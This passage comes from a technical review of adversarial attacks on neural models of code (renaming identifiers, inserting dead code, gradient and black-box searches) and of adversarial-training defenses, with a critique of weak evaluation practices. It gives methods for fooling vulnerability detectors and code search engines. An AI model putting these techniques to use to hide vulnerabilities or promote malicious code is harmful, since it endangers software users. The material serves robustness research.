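A joint search updates the choice of sites (z) and the tokens placed there (u) together in each round. It tends to get stuck because the value of editing a site depends on the token that would go there, and the best token depends on the site. Srikant and colleagues therefore also tried alternating optimization, which improves the choice of sites while holding the tokens fixed, then improves the tokens while holding the sites fixed. Each round takes twice as much computation as a round of joint search. But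 alternating search leveled off after about three rounds and joint search after about ten, so alternating search took less computation overall.

Both searches had trouble with a jagged loss. A tiny change in u could move the loss sharply up or down, so the gradient at one point was a poor guide to what lay nearby. The remedy was to replace the loss at each point with an average over ten random points close to it:

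smoothed loss(z, u) = average of L(z, u + 0.01 · τ) over ten random vectors τ of length at most 1

Averaging gradients flattens small bumps in the loss and leaves the broad slope the search needs, but it takes about ten times as many gradient computations. Srikant and colleagues smoothed only over u, because this gave most of the benefit and saved time. Athalye and colleagues had averaged gradients in a similar way to get past defenses that add randomness. Here the model is not random, and its loss is jagged even without a defense.

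In an example from the paper's appendix, the new attack succeeds only with smoothing. A Python method begins with `def __call__(self, *a, **ka)` and copies its arguments into the object's attributes. The model correctly predicts `call`. The older attack renames the loop variable `key` to `save`, and the new attack without smoothing renames the parameter `a` to `copies`, but neither changes the prediction. With smoothing, the new attack renames `a` to `datetime`, and the model predicts `create`.

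### How weak the older attack was

Srikant and colleagues tested the attacks on seq2seq, again with the task of predicting a function's name. They used only functions that the model had named entirely correctly, about 2,800 in Python and 2,300 in Java. Their attack success rate is the percentage of correct output tokens that became wrong. These are the rates for models without any defense:

| Attack | Python, 1 site | Python, 5 sites | Java, 1 site | Java, 5 sites |
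|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sites and tokens | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Older attack | 19.87 | 37.50 | 22.93 | 33.16 |
| Joint search | 23.32 | 41.95 | 23.26 | 33.65 |
| Alternating search | 23.16 | 43.53 | 25.95 | 33.41 |
| Joint search, smoothed | 23.95 | 48.70 | 26.71 | 38.30 |
| Alternating search, smoothed | 30.25 | 51.68 | 29.08 | 40.53 |

Smoothed alternating search was the strongest attack in all four settings. The unsmoothed searches chose tokens by the same method as the older attack, so their lead over it measures the value of choosing sites well. For alternating search on Python with one site, choosing the site added 3.3 points and smoothing added another 7.1. On Java with five sites, smoothing added about 7 points, but choosing the sites added only a quarter of a point, possibly because five random picks already cover most of the sites in a short method. Most of the improvement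 therefore came from a better search for tokens, although the paper's main idea is the joint choice of site and token.

The paper's introduction gives a 1.5-fold increase in success on Python and Java, but this is correct only for Python with one site. The increase was 1.4-fold on Python with five sites, and on Java it was 1.3-fold with one site and 1.2-fold with five.

The older attack also did no better when it ran for more rounds, as Ramakrishnan and colleagues had found. This is a warning sign, even though it means the attack passes Carlini and colleagues' test of doubling the number of rounds. The attack passes because its search is stuck, not because it has found the worst program. It fails their other test, that an iterative attack should beat a single step. Since the model had no defense that could have hidden its gradients, the problem must be in the attack.

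Other researchers found further evidence that the older attack was weak. Chen and colleagues describe STRATA, an attack that needs no gradients. Trained models tend to give their most frequent tokens larger embeddings, and STRATA exploits this by swapping in tokens that are frequent or have large embeddings. This simple method outperformed the older gradient attack on code2seq, so the older attack isn't a demanding test of a defense.

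The comparison may exaggerate the new attack's lead or the difficulty of the task. Srikant and colleagues say their version of the older attack picks sites at random and optimizes the tokens there, but the original kept the most damaging of several tries, so it may have been stronger. The zeros for random edits are also surprising, because in the earlier experiments five edits with random names roughly halved an undefended seq2seq model's F1 on one Java dataset. Functions that a model names perfectly are probably harder to disturb than the rest, but it's odd that random edits to thousands of them changed fewer than one token in a hundred.

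The attack doesn't depend on any one kind of edit. When the best attack couldn't insert print statements, which don't strictly preserve behavior, its success on Python fell from 30.25% to 26.46% when it could edit one site and hardly changed when it could edit five. Srikant and colleagues also trained a model on code in which placeholders replaced the names of variables and parameters. This lowered the model's F1 from 33.74 to 30.90 and didn't make it robust. The best attack still succeeded on 31.43% of tokens with one site and 48.54% with five. Hiding these names leaves other places to attack, such as the names of an object's fields and the contents of dead code.

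Allowing edits at twenty sites instead of five raised the best attack's success rate only from about 50% to about 60%. The older attack leveled off only after ten sites, so allowing more edits partly made up for its weaker search.

### The defended models under the stronger attack

Srikant and colleagues then trained two more seq2seq models on Python, one against the older attack and one against smoothed alternating search. They attacked each model in three ways, with one site per program. Lower numbers mean a more robust model.

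| Training | Older attack | Alternating search | Alternating search, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.87 | 23.16 | 30.25 |
| Adversarial, older attack | 17.99 | 18.87 | 19.11 |
| Adversarial, smoothed alternating search | 12.73 | 13.01 | 13.75 |

The middle row has the most important result. The model trained against the older attack lost 17.99% of its correct tokens to that attack and 19.11% to the strongest one, a difference of 1.1 points. On the undefended model, the difference between the same two attacks was 10.4 points. If the defense had only taught the model to resist the names the older attack tends to choose, the stronger search should have found many other names that worked, but it found very few.

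In the table, the older training reduced the older attack's success rate only slightly, from 19.87% to 17.99%, but it reduced the stronger attack's success rate by more than a third, from 30.25% to 19.11%. A better attack usually makes a defense look worse, but this one made the defense look much more useful because the older attack had missed many of the undefended model's failures. Evaluators therefore need to run a strong attack on the undefended model as well, or they may discard a defense that works.

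The small benefit under the older attack is hard to reconcile with the much larger gains that Ramakrishnan and colleagues reported on the same collection of Python programs. The two groups used different measures, which may partly explain the gap. F1 under attack also rises when training improves a model's predictions on unedited programs, while a success rate calculated only from initially correct predictions does not reflect such gains. The training may also have been weaker because it used a possibly weaker version of the older attack.

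Training against the stronger search worked better still. It reduced the strongest attack's success rate to 13.75%, compared with 19.11% for the older training. *Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization* (2020) states the general rule that an attack that finds examples with higher loss usually trains a better model. Chen and colleagues summarize a similar result in their survey. Training with examples from CARROT-A, a gradient-guided attack that can change whole statements as well as names, improved robustness by a factor of 5.3 on average, compared with 1.7 for training with examples from Metropolis-Hastings sampling. Such factors depend heavily on the attack used to measure them, and Chen and colleagues don't name it.

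The 13.75% is less well tested than the 19.11%. The model trained the older way was tested against a stronger attack than the one used in its training, but the model trained against smoothed alternating search was tested only against that search and two weaker attacks. Nobody knows how well the second model would withstand a search that improved on smoothed alternating search by as much again.

The middle row also has a less favorable reading. All three attacks follow gradients, so their results may agree only because training made the gradients misleading. Smoothing helps against a jagged loss but can't recover a direction that the gradients no longer contain. Agreement among three related attacks is weaker evidence than agreement with an attack that works differently, such as ALERT's genetic search, which uses only confidence scores.

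When an attack can change only one site, an even better test is to try every token at every site. A function with ten sites and a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens has 100,000 one-site variants. Testing all of them for a sample of 100 functions would take ten million predictions, which is manageable for a network as small as seq2seq. The result would be the exact worst case for those functions instead of an upper bound on robustness. Srikant and colleagues report no such test. They also don't combine the three attacks by taking the worst result for each function, which could raise the rates in the table a little.

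### What the one-site test leaves out

The biggest limitation is that the test attacks defended models at only one site. On the undefended Python model, going from one site to five raised the best attack's success from 30.25% to 51.68%, but neither the main paper nor its appendix attacks a defended model at five sites. Ramakrishnan and colleagues did test defended models with five edits and found that much of the benefit survived, but they used the older, weaker search.

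The result also comes from a single architecture. Srikant and colleagues left out code2seq, partly because it used a different software framework and partly because they expected a similar network to behave similarly. But in the earlier experiments, adversarial training helped code2seq less than half as much as seq2seq, so the defense may also hold up less well on code2seq under a better search.

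Two of the original eight edits, wrapping the code in try/catch and unrolling a loop, are also missing. Srikant and colleagues dropped them to keep the search small, saying they resemble other edits and have a negligible effect. That's true of loop unrolling, but in the earlier tests on one Java dataset, try/catch with a gradient-chosen name was the most damaging single edit for seq2seq. It may matter less in Python, but it's a strange edit to leave out of an attack meant to be stronger.

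The success rates are percentages of output tokens, not programs. If every name had two tokens, a success rate of 19.11% could mean that anywhere from 19% to 38% of the functions got a wrong name, so the true share of failures is probably higher than the table suggests. Comparisons between attacks are more reliable, provided the attacks tend to spoil similar numbers of tokens per name. The paper also gives no scores for the defended models on unedited programs, so readers can't tell whether the added robustness came with worse performance on those programs.

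### Training on the strongest reachable program

Gao, Wang and Wang (2023) also developed an attack and a defense together in *Discrete Adversarial Attack to Models of Code*. Their attack, DaK, uses material from other programs instead of following a gradient. Chen and colleagues classify it as black-box.

DaK has three parts. The Destroyer rewrites the input program with semantics-preserving transformations to weaken the features the model relies on. The Finder collects programs that the model already gives the attacker's chosen label and picks out the features that contribute most to that label. The Merger inserts these features into the target program. For example, to make a sorting function look like a search function, an attacker would first disguise the lines most typical of sorting. They would then find the features that make the model recognize real search functions and add them in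 a form that doesn't affect the result, such as dead code.

The gradient attacks in this section pick one token at a time from a vocabulary, while DaK can insert whole pieces of code that already work on the model. DaK is a useful second test for adversarial training because misleading gradients wouldn't stop it. According to Chen and colleagues, it beat two earlier attacks on undefended versions of code2vec, CodeBERT and GGNN, a network that processes programs as graphs. Those attacks were DAMP (the gradient attack of Yefet and colleagues) and Imitator (which searches a tree of program transformations).

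The defense, EverI, trains the model on the strongest adversarial example it can find for each program x. In principle, it searches the program's transitive closure T(x), the set of all programs that any chain of semantics-preserving transformations can reach from x. EverI has the same training goal as the method of Ramakrishnan and colleagues, but with no limit on the number of edits. Chen and colleagues say this makes EverI applicable, in theory, against every adversarial attack. The reasoning is that if a model gets even the worst program in T(x) right, no attack that stays within T(x) can fool it.

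In practice, the argument holds only if the search finds the worst program in T(x). T(x) is usually infinite, because an attacker can always add another line of dead code. Even with a limit on the number of edits, Ramakrishnan and colleagues proved that finding the worst program is PSPACE-hard in general. And a model that handles every variant of its training programs may still fail on variants of new ones. What EverI can achieve in theory is therefore a poor guide to how robust a trained model will be. The model's robustness depends on the search used in training, and only further attacks can measure it.

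Gao and colleagues strengthened this search by extending existing attacks. For DAMP, they added more gradient steps and random starting points. A search that gets stuck from one starting point may succeed from another. For Imitator, which searches a tree whose branches are transformations, they widened the tree to consider more alternatives at each step and deepened it to allow longer chains of transformations.

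Imitator was already a strong attack. Quiring and colleagues built it to mislead models that identify a program's author, and Chen and colleagues report that it succeeded 99% of the time when any wrong author would do. When it had to imitate a particular author, it succeeded 77.3% of the time against one model and 81.3% against another. It is also slow. *Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization* reports that each adversarial example takes minutes to generate, mostly on CPUs rather than the GPUs that train the model. At one minute each, one process would need 104 days for a single pass over 150,000 training programs, and training needs fresh examples as the model changes. Searching a wider and deeper tree would take even longer. The 2020 paper therefore calls adversarial training with such attacks impractical and proposes normalizing programs instead.

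Chen and colleagues report that EverI protected models from discrete attacks better than either standard adversarial training or Yefet and colleagues' outlier detection, which looks for names that seem out of place. The survey gives no success rates, so the size of the advantage is unclear. It describes the extra steps, random starts and larger trees as part of EverI's training, but doesn't specify whether the attacks in the final tests had the same improvements, or which of them ran a new search against the finished models.

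How much the comparison proves depends on these details. If EverI was trained with the enlarged searches and then tested against the original DAMP and Imitator, the test was easier than the training. The seq2seq experiments suggest, as a rough guide, that an easier test makes a defense look only slightly better. The model trained against smoothed alternating search lost 12.73% of its tokens to the older attack and 13.75% to the attack it had trained on. The difference could be much larger for attacks as unlike each other as DAMP, Imitator and DaK. DaK would be the most informative test if EverI had not trained against it and DaK's Finder had collected features from the defended model. If the features came from fooling an undefended model, DaK would be a static attack.

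## Fine-tuned code models tested on saved adversarial examples

Researchers trained most of the defended models described so far from scratch. Most code models now start from a pre-trained model, such as CodeBERT, that has already learned from a large body of code. A developer then fine-tunes it, or trains it further, on one task. Fine-tuning can also serve as a defense that takes little compute. The developer attacks the model once, adds the resulting adversarial examples to the training data and fine-tunes again. Many papers then test the new model with a static attack, using adversarial examples saved from the old model. New attacks run against some of the same models have given very different results.

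### The recipe

Yang and colleagues used this method with ALERT, their attack that gives variables natural-looking new names. They ran ALERT on each training program that the model classified correctly and that had a local variable to rename. They kept the first adversarial example it found or, if it found none, the version that most lowered the model's confidence in the right label. They then fine-tuned the model on the original training data plus these programs. Because the search ran only once, against the original model, this is closer to data augmentation than to adversarial training in the strict sense.

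The test reused the adversarial examples that sampling, greedy search and full ALERT had found against the undefended models. The table shows the percentage of these examples that the fine-tuned models got right.

| Model and search | Vulnerability detection | Clone detection | Authorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, sampling | 80.46 | 59.33 | 63.89 |
| CodeBERT, greedy search | 87.93 | 91.38 | 83.97 |
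| CodeBERT, full ALERT | 88.11 | 87.31 | 87.36 |
| GraphCodeBERT, sampling | 80.81 | 48.28 | 98.72 |
| GraphCodeBERT, greedy search | 88.84 | 91.23 | 96.40 |
| GraphCodeBERT, full ALERT | 89.04 | 91.70 | 96.21 |

Clone detection is deciding whether two pieces of code do the same thing, and the authorship task is identifying which of 66 programmers wrote a file. The paper's abstract gives these results as average accuracy gains of 87.59% for CodeBERT and 92.32% for GraphCodeBERT across the three tasks.

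### Why a replay can overstate robustness

The gains look large partly because the original model got every saved example wrong, so it scores 0% on the set. Almost any other model would do better. ALERT stops at the first edit that works, so many saved examples probably lie just past the point where the original model changed its answer, and a small change to the model could correct them. Retraining on clean data with a different random seed might also correct some and would be a fairer baseline, but Yang and colleagues don't report one. Vulnerability and clone detection have only two possible answers, so random guessing would score about 50%. The fine-tuned GraphCodeBERT scored slightly less than that, 48.28%, on the clone detection examples found by sampling.

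A more serious problem is that the attacker searched for weaknesses in the model before it was fine-tuned. Suppose an attacker may rename one variable, `buffer`, to any of three names.

| Name | `buffer` | `queue` | `stack` | `cache` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | right | wrong | right | right |
| After fine-tuning | right | right | wrong | right |

The attack on the old model finds `queue`, and the evaluator saves that version of the program. Fine-tuning corrects the model's answer for `queue` but creates a new error at `stack`. The defended model scores 100% when the saved version is replayed, although an attacker can still fool it on this program as easily as before. Its robust accuracy is 0% both before and after fine-tuning.

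The saved set also leaves out every program on which the old attack failed. On clone detection, ALERT fooled the original GraphCodeBERT on only 7.96% of the programs it attacked. Replaying the saved examples doesn't test the other 92%, and fine-tuning may have made some of them easier to attack.

When a task has only two possible answers, a model can do well on the replay by learning to reverse the old model's answers, because the right answer to each saved example is the opposite of the old model's answer. A model that reversed all of the old CodeBERT's answers on clone detection would score 100% on the replay and about 3% on ordinary programs. Fine-tuning wouldn't go that far, because the training data still includes all the unedited programs, but it could have a milder effect of the same kind. For example, if the old model treats certain names as signs of a vulnerability, ALERT puts those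 names into safe functions, and fine-tuning trains the model to label the results safe. The model may then start to treat the names as signs of safety, and an attacker could use them to hide a real vulnerability.

The defense may still work, because fine-tuning may also teach a model to rely less on names in general, which would help against new attacks as well as old ones. Testing on saved adversarial examples can't show whether the model has learned this or has only adapted to the old attacks.

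### The same test in later papers

Nguyen, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Code Models with Discriminative Graph Patterns*, also tested fine-tuned models on saved adversarial examples, but added examples from other attacks. Their own attack, GraphCodeAttack, looks for small code structures that tend to occur with particular predictions, such as an `if` statement containing a certain kind of comparison. It inserts these structures as dead code and uses a separate language model to fill in the names and values. They also used a version of CARROT that renames variables at random.

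They tested the fine-tuned models that Yang and colleagues had published on examples that each of the three attacks had found against the original models. The models' accuracy, in percent, was as follows.

| Model fine-tuned on ALERT's examples | ALERT's examples | CARROT's examples | GraphCodeAttack's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability detection, CodeBERT | 88.1 | 53.6 | 57.9 |
| Vulnerability detection, GraphCodeBERT | 89.0 | 52.4 | 58.2 |
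| Clone detection, CodeBERT | 91.9 | 96.1 | 93.4 |
| Clone detection, GraphCodeBERT | 91.0 | 90.3 | 91.4 |
| Authorship, CodeBERT | 87.4 | 67.8 | 60.7 |
| Authorship, GraphCodeBERT | 96.2 | 2.5 | 2.7 |

On clone detection, the defense carried over to the other attacks. On vulnerability detection, accuracy fell almost to chance, even against CARROT, which, like ALERT, only renames variables. The gap is widest for GraphCodeBERT on authorship attribution, where the model got 96.2% of ALERT's examples right and under 3% of the other attacks' examples. That result calls for some caution because a GraphCodeBERT model fine-tuned on CARROT's own examples got none of the saved CARROT examples right, which suggests that something may have gone wrong in the training or the test.

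Even this broader test on saved examples is easy, since all the examples came from attacks on the old models. Failing it clearly shows that a defense is weak, but a defense that passes, as on clone detection, still needs to be tested with a new attack.

Yin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-generated Code with Subtle Modification by Adversarial Training*, applied the method to a model that distinguishes code written by language models from code written by people. The undefended detector was easy to fool. Renaming a loop variable from `j` to `n` in one Java method changed its prediction from machine-written, with 99.99% confidence, to human-written, with 99.95% confidence. The defended version, CodeGPTSensor+, trains on examples from MIST, a genetic search that combines renaming with rewrites such as turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop. Yin and colleagues attacked a random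 10% of the training programs, mixed the results with unedited programs in a 30:70 ratio, and fine-tuned for one pass over the data.

Yin and colleagues also used MIST to make the main test set. On that set, the detector's accuracy rose from 32.5% to 94.4% for Java and from 26.0% to 96.9% for Python, with almost no change on unedited code. These figures show that the detector learned to handle the kind of edit MIST makes, but they report no test in which MIST or any other attack searched for new edits against CodeGPTSensor+ itself.

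In a second experiment, which used other attacks, Yin and colleagues split the test set in half, attacked one half to get training examples, and attacked the other half to get test examples. They credit this protocol to Tian and colleagues, who developed the CODA attack in *Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models* (2023). The split keeps versions of the same program from appearing in both training and testing, but it does not make the attack adaptive, because the test half contains only examples that fooled the original detector.

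In this experiment, models generally did best when the training and test examples came from the same attack. Yin and colleagues take this as a sign that the protection is specific to the attack used in training. The best evidence to the contrary in their results is that detectors trained on MIST correctly classified 96.1% and 99.3% of the Python examples from another attack, MOAA. But MOAA and MIST both run a genetic search with several objectives and choose names in much the same way, so this is an easy test of whether the defense works against other attacks.

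### Strike's table of attack against attack

The practice continued into 2026. In September, *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presented Strike, an attack that uses a language model to insert harmless lines, rewrite loops and conditions, and reorder independent statements, and then renames identifiers. On vulnerability detection, Strike fooled undefended CodeBERT, CodeGPT and CodeT5 models on an average of 98.54% of the programs they had classified correctly, compared with 93.32% for CODA.

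Strike is better checked than most attacks on code. Duan and colleagues compiled and ran about 88% of the eligible programs in their vulnerability data, and at least 98.4% of the edited versions behaved like the originals. (They say the data came from the Juliet test suite. However, the number of programs and CodeBERT's clean accuracy are identical to those that Yang and colleagues reported for functions from FFmpeg and QEMU, so it's unclear which programs some of the figures describe.)

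To test fine-tuning as a defense, they split each test set into two parts, S1 and S2. They ran each attack on S1 and added the results to the training data. They then ran each attack on S2 and kept the successes as fixed test sets. The fine-tuned models' accuracy on Strike's vulnerability detection examples, in percent, was:

| Fine-tuned on examples from | CodeBERT | CodeGPT | CodeT5 | Average |
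|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike | 64.94 | 72.08 | 68.83 | 68.62 |
| CODA | 58.09 | 62.17 | 45.82 | 55.36 |
| ALERT | 47.41 | 58.50 | 46.62 | 50.84 |

Models fine-tuned on ALERT's examples did no better than random guessing on Strike's. Training on renamed variables evidently doesn't prepare a model for inserted lines and rewritten loops. Models fine-tuned on Strike's examples did better, but they had seen the same attack in training, and they still got almost a third of the examples wrong.

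The choice of training attack mattered much less for code summarization, where the model describes a function in a sentence. Duan and colleagues scored the summaries with BLEU-4, which measures overlap with a reference summary, and counted an attack as successful if it reduced the score to 0. On ALERT's saved examples, models fine-tuned on ALERT scored 12.93, slightly below models fine-tuned on BeamAttack, another renaming attack (13.56), or on Strike (13.64). All of them scored well below the roughly 20 that such models get on unedited code.

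Duan and colleagues say that their test measures performance across attacks on these fixed subsets, not robustness over the full test distribution. They tested all the fine-tuned models on the same saved programs, so no search was adapted to any of them. They also attacked two newer models, StarCoderBase-1B and Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, and Strike succeeded 99.96% of the time on the second. But they report fine-tuning defenses only for the three older models.

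### Fresh attacks on ALERT's models

Yang and colleagues had put their fine-tuned models online, which let others attack them directly. In *A Black-Box Attack on Code Models via Representation Nearest Neighbor Search*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023) attacked them with their own renaming attack, RNNS, and with MHM, the Metropolis-Hastings renaming attack from 2020, this time without requiring the new names to look natural.

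RNNS draws on a large stock of variable names from real programs. A separate network, E, turns each name into a list of numbers, so that similar names lie close together. The attack begins with the variables whose names affect the model's output the most. After each round, it compares the best name so far with the previous best and predicts where an even better one might lie:

step = 0.8 · (previous step) + 0.2 · [E(current name) − E(previous name)]

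search point = E(current name) + step

It then takes the 60 allowed names closest to the search point and tries each one on the model. Like ALERT, it needs only the model's confidence scores. The prediction lets it search a much larger set of names without trying them all.

The table compares replaying the saved adversarial examples with running fresh attacks on CodeBERT, with all figures in percentages. The replay column shows accuracy, so higher is better for the defense. The other columns show attack success rates, so lower is better.

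| Task | Replay accuracy, fine-tuned | RNNS, undefended | RNNS, fine-tuned | MHM, undefended | MHM, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone detection | 87.31 | 46.50 | 12.90 | 39.66 | 28.17 |
| Authorship | 87.36 | 73.39 | 51.88 | 64.70 | 43.26 |
| Vulnerability detection | 88.11 | 69.18 | 95.37 | 50.51 | 92.23 |

On the replayed examples, the defense looked equally good on all three tasks. Against new attacks, it helped a lot on clone detection against RNNS, helped somewhat on authorship, and made the vulnerability detector much easier to fool. If the fine-tuned detector kept its clean accuracy of about 64%, RNNS would reduce that to 3%, compared with about 20% for the undefended model. Attacking the detector also took fewer queries per program on average, with RNNS needing 282 instead of 588 and MHM needing 284 instead of 862. On the other two tasks, both attacks needed more queries.

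Zhang, Ma and colleagues don't explain the result for vulnerability detection. The result is consistent with fine-tuning having reversed how certain names affected the model's predictions, but they didn't test that. It is also consistent with the earlier finding that this detector did little better than chance on examples saved from other attacks.

The clone detection results show why testing with one new attack isn't enough. RNNS was the stronger attack on the undefended model, but MHM succeeded more than twice as often on the fine-tuned one. Testing the fine-tuned model with only RNNS, because it had been stronger before, would have given a success rate of 12.90%, when the worst case is at least 28.17%. MHM may have worked better because it uses unusual identifier names, which the model had not learned to handle from ALERT's natural ones.

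The comparison is sound for clone and vulnerability detection, where the two papers report identical clean accuracy for the undefended models. For authorship, Yang and colleagues report 90.35% and Zhang, Ma and colleagues report 82.57%, so the undefended models may differ. The authorship test set also has only 132 files. The vulnerability detection result is too large to depend on such details.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues also trained their own defended models on RNNS's examples, using a contrastive method that teaches a model to represent the original and edited versions of a program similarly. On vulnerability detection, RNNS succeeded against the new model 40.46% of the time and MHM 23.69%, far below their success rates against ALERT's model. Fine-tuning on adversarial examples can therefore work much better than it did for ALERT's model, but the two defenses used different training methods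 and different examples, so it isn't clear which caused the improvement.

The new defense protected less evenly against the three attacks on Java250, a set of Java programs that the model classifies by the problem they solve. Retraining reduced RNNS's success from 75.12% to 19.67% but ALERT's only from 50.50% to 42.91%. ALERT, the weakest attack on the undefended model, was by far the strongest on the retrained one.

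A similar gap between saved and fresh attacks appears in code search. *Vulnerable Code Search* (2026) reports that a model fine-tuned in one way resisted static attacks but was still highly vulnerable to attacks generated against it.

### Which larger budgets are fair

The objection that a stronger attack violates the threat model is weakest when the attack only searches harder. More queries don't change which programs the attacker may submit, so an adversarial example found on the ten-thousandth try is as valid as one found on the first. The exception is a threat model that limits queries, for example because the model is hosted by a company that charges for each query or blocks suspicious users. Such limits don't apply if the attacker can download the model.

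*An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (Du, Wen and colleagues, 2023) compared five black-box attacks on three undefended models and found that attacks with higher success rates usually made more queries, though the link was weak. ALERT made the most queries, 1,946 per program on average, but succeeded only 20.32% of the time, while MHM made 1,614 and succeeded 57.83% of the time.

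The freedom to choose names probably explains much of MHM's lead. When Yang and colleagues restricted MHM to ALERT's natural names, it did worse than ALERT on all six of their models. It did better than ALERT on all nine models that Du and colleagues tested, where they let it choose names at random.

Allowing more edits or stranger names is harder to judge, because it changes which programs the attacker may submit. Du and colleagues let attacks on CodeBERT rename either one identifier or up to three within one kind of statement. On clone detection, raising the limit from one to three increased MHM's success rate from 16.11% to 26.05% for names in `for` statements, but only from 11.08% to 11.26% for names in `return` statements, perhaps because few `return` statements contain more than one name to change.

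RNNS normally accepts only names that are similar to the original and differ from it in length by fewer than four characters. Zhang, Ma and colleagues also ran it without these limits on 18 undefended models, and its success rate rose on all of them. They report gains of about 2 to 8.35 points in the text, but their table shows gains of 1.7 to 18.4. The largest was for CodeBERT on authorship, from 73.39% to 91.74%, so the 8.35 is probably a typo for 18.35. They did not repeat this test on the defended models, so it is unknown how much more vulnerable those would be without the limits.

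Those who favor strict limits argue that reviewers would reject strange code in practice. Yang and colleagues cite a study of the Eclipse and Mozilla projects in which 21.7% of rejected patches had bad names or broke coding conventions. Du and colleagues add that MHM may succeed so often because its odd names put programs outside the model's training distribution. On this view, MHM's success shows only that models do badly on code that programmers wouldn't write.

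The second argument explains why the attack works but doesn't show that it is unfair. An attacker chooses the input and has good reason to choose one unlike the training data. Whether such programs are a fair test depends on what the defense is claimed to withstand and on who will see the code. A project that also screens out unnatural names has added a separate defense, which needs its own test.

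The objection does little to defend ALERT's vulnerability detector, because RNNS, with its limits enabled, stayed close to ALERT's rules. In attacks on the undefended CodeBERT detector, RNNS renamed an average of 3.4 variables per program and ALERT renamed 3.5. RNNS changed the length of a name by an average of 2.1 characters, compared with 1.4 for ALERT and 6.6 for MHM. A defender could plausibly dismiss MHM's 92.23% success rate as a result of strange names, but not RNNS's 95.37%.

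GraphCodeAttack's results are easier to discount. On vulnerability detection with CodeBERT, the tokens it inserted lengthened the average program by more than half. Those tokens are also dead code, which a model fine-tuned only on renamed variables was never claimed to resist.

In code summarization, large changes to names may change the right answer, whereas renaming variables doesn't remove a vulnerability. When Du and colleagues let MHM rename up to three identifiers among a method's name and parameters, the attack succeeded against CodeBERT 88.81% of the time. But readers rely partly on a method's name to understand its purpose, so a person who saw a misleading name might also write a different summary.

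Strict limits make least sense for detecting authors or machine-written code. The likely attacker is a programmer who wants to stay anonymous or a student who wants to pass off a model's work as their own. Both hand in the program themselves and can rename every variable without a project's maintainers having to approve the names, so the larger budget is the realistic one for these tasks.

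## A code search defense attacked before and after fine-tuning

Different research groups ran the saved and fresh attacks on ALERT's models with different search methods, which may explain some of the gap between their results. *Vulnerable Code Search* allows a cleaner comparison because it uses the same attack for both. A team at the University of Southern California fine-tuned a code search model in two ways, tested both versions on saved adversarial examples, and then ran the attack again on the fine-tuned models.

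### Search by similarity

A code search engine takes a question in plain English and returns the functions most likely to answer it. Running a large language model over millions of functions for every query would cost too much, so most engines rely on embeddings. An encoder network turns each function into a list of numbers, its embedding, before anyone searches. When a query q arrives, the same network E embeds it too, and the engine ranks each function c by cosine similarity:

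sim(q, c) = E(q) · E(c) / (‖E(q)‖ ‖E(c)‖)

The similarity is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The team defended CodeT5+, a small network with 110 million parameters. In *CodeT5+*, Wang, Le and colleagues (2023) trained its encoder to move each function's embedding toward that of its own description and away from those of other descriptions.

A model trained this way may learn to match words instead of meaning. In *OASIS*, Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2025) give the example of the query "Get a parameter from a layer in the network." Functions called `getParameter` and `get_layer_output` share more words with the query than the correct answer, `find`, does. Their model, also named OASIS, learns from graded similarity scores for wrong answers so that it can tell a nearly correct function from an unrelated one.

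Several members of the USC team had already measured how much search models depend on names. In *CLARC*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave C and C++ functions random names and recorded the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which averages 1 divided by the position of the right answer. On the simplest functions, CodeT5+'s MRR fell from 58.84 to 29.52 out of 100, and OASIS's fell from 86.54 to 78.74. Fine-tuning CodeT5+ on randomly named code raised its MRR to 75.89 with the original names and 60.93 with random ones, which left a gap about half as large as before.

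That experiment took helpful names away from right answers. The attack in *Vulnerable Code Search* gives misleading names to wrong ones.

### Making irrelevant code look relevant

The attacker chooses a query and a function that doesn't answer it, perhaps one containing malicious code, and wants that function near the top of the results. The attacker may rename identifiers before the engine indexes the code, for example by publishing it in an open-source repository. In one case, the query is "fastest way to load data" and the function, `write_fits`, writes a table to a file. The attack renames it `load_fast` and changes its variables to match. CodeT5+'s similarity score rises from 0.26 to 0.68, although the function still writes data and is still a wrong answer. (The team checked that edited code still parsed and that its syntax tree kept the same structure, but reports no tests that ran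 it.)

The model splits names into tokens. Write e(t) for the embedding of token t at the network's input, and g(i) for the gradient of the similarity with respect to the input at position i. If t occurs at the positions P within one identifier, replacing it with t′ changes the similarity by approximately

influence(t, t′) = [e(t′) − e(t)] · [sum of g(i) over all i in P]

This is the same kind of linear estimate that the k-adversary uses. Summing over all the positions accounts for the fact that every occurrence of a name must change together. The attack then adds a bonus for tokens that resemble a word in the query:

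score(t, t′) = influence(t, t′) + 0.1 · [maximum over query tokens q of e(q) · e(t′)]

Two variables can't share a new name, so the attack has to choose which variable gets which token. Suppose that `data` would add 9 points in place of `tab` and 7 in place of `hdus`, while `load` would add 8 and 2. Giving `tab` its highest-scoring token, `data`, leaves `load` for `hdus` and totals 9 + 2 = 11, but the other assignment totals 8 + 7 = 15. The attack finds the best assignment with the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for matching problems.

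New names must also keep the old style, with at least as many underscores or capital letters as before. This makes the code look less suspicious and costs the attack almost nothing. On 10,000 pairs of queries and functions, it raised CodeT5+'s similarity by an average of 38.86 with the style rule and 39.48 without it. (These changes and the similarities below are multiplied by 100.)

The attack repeats the process for five rounds, recomputing the gradient each time, and keeps the highest-scoring version, which may be the original. The change in similarity therefore can't be negative on the model under attack. Running ten rounds instead of five against the undefended model added less than 2 points.

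### Robust-only and mixed fine-tuning

Both defenses teach CodeT5+ to rank attacked functions below right answers. In the first, robust-only fine-tuning, each training query comes with its correct function and with irrelevant functions that the attack has disguised for that query. The team used a cross-entropy loss. Its usual form in retrieval is

loss = −log { exp(s⁺/τ) / [exp(s⁺/τ) + sum of exp(s⁻/τ) over the wrong functions] }

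where s⁺ is the query's similarity to the right function, s⁻ its similarity to a wrong one, and τ a constant that sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences. The loss is small when the right function scores well above all the wrong ones.

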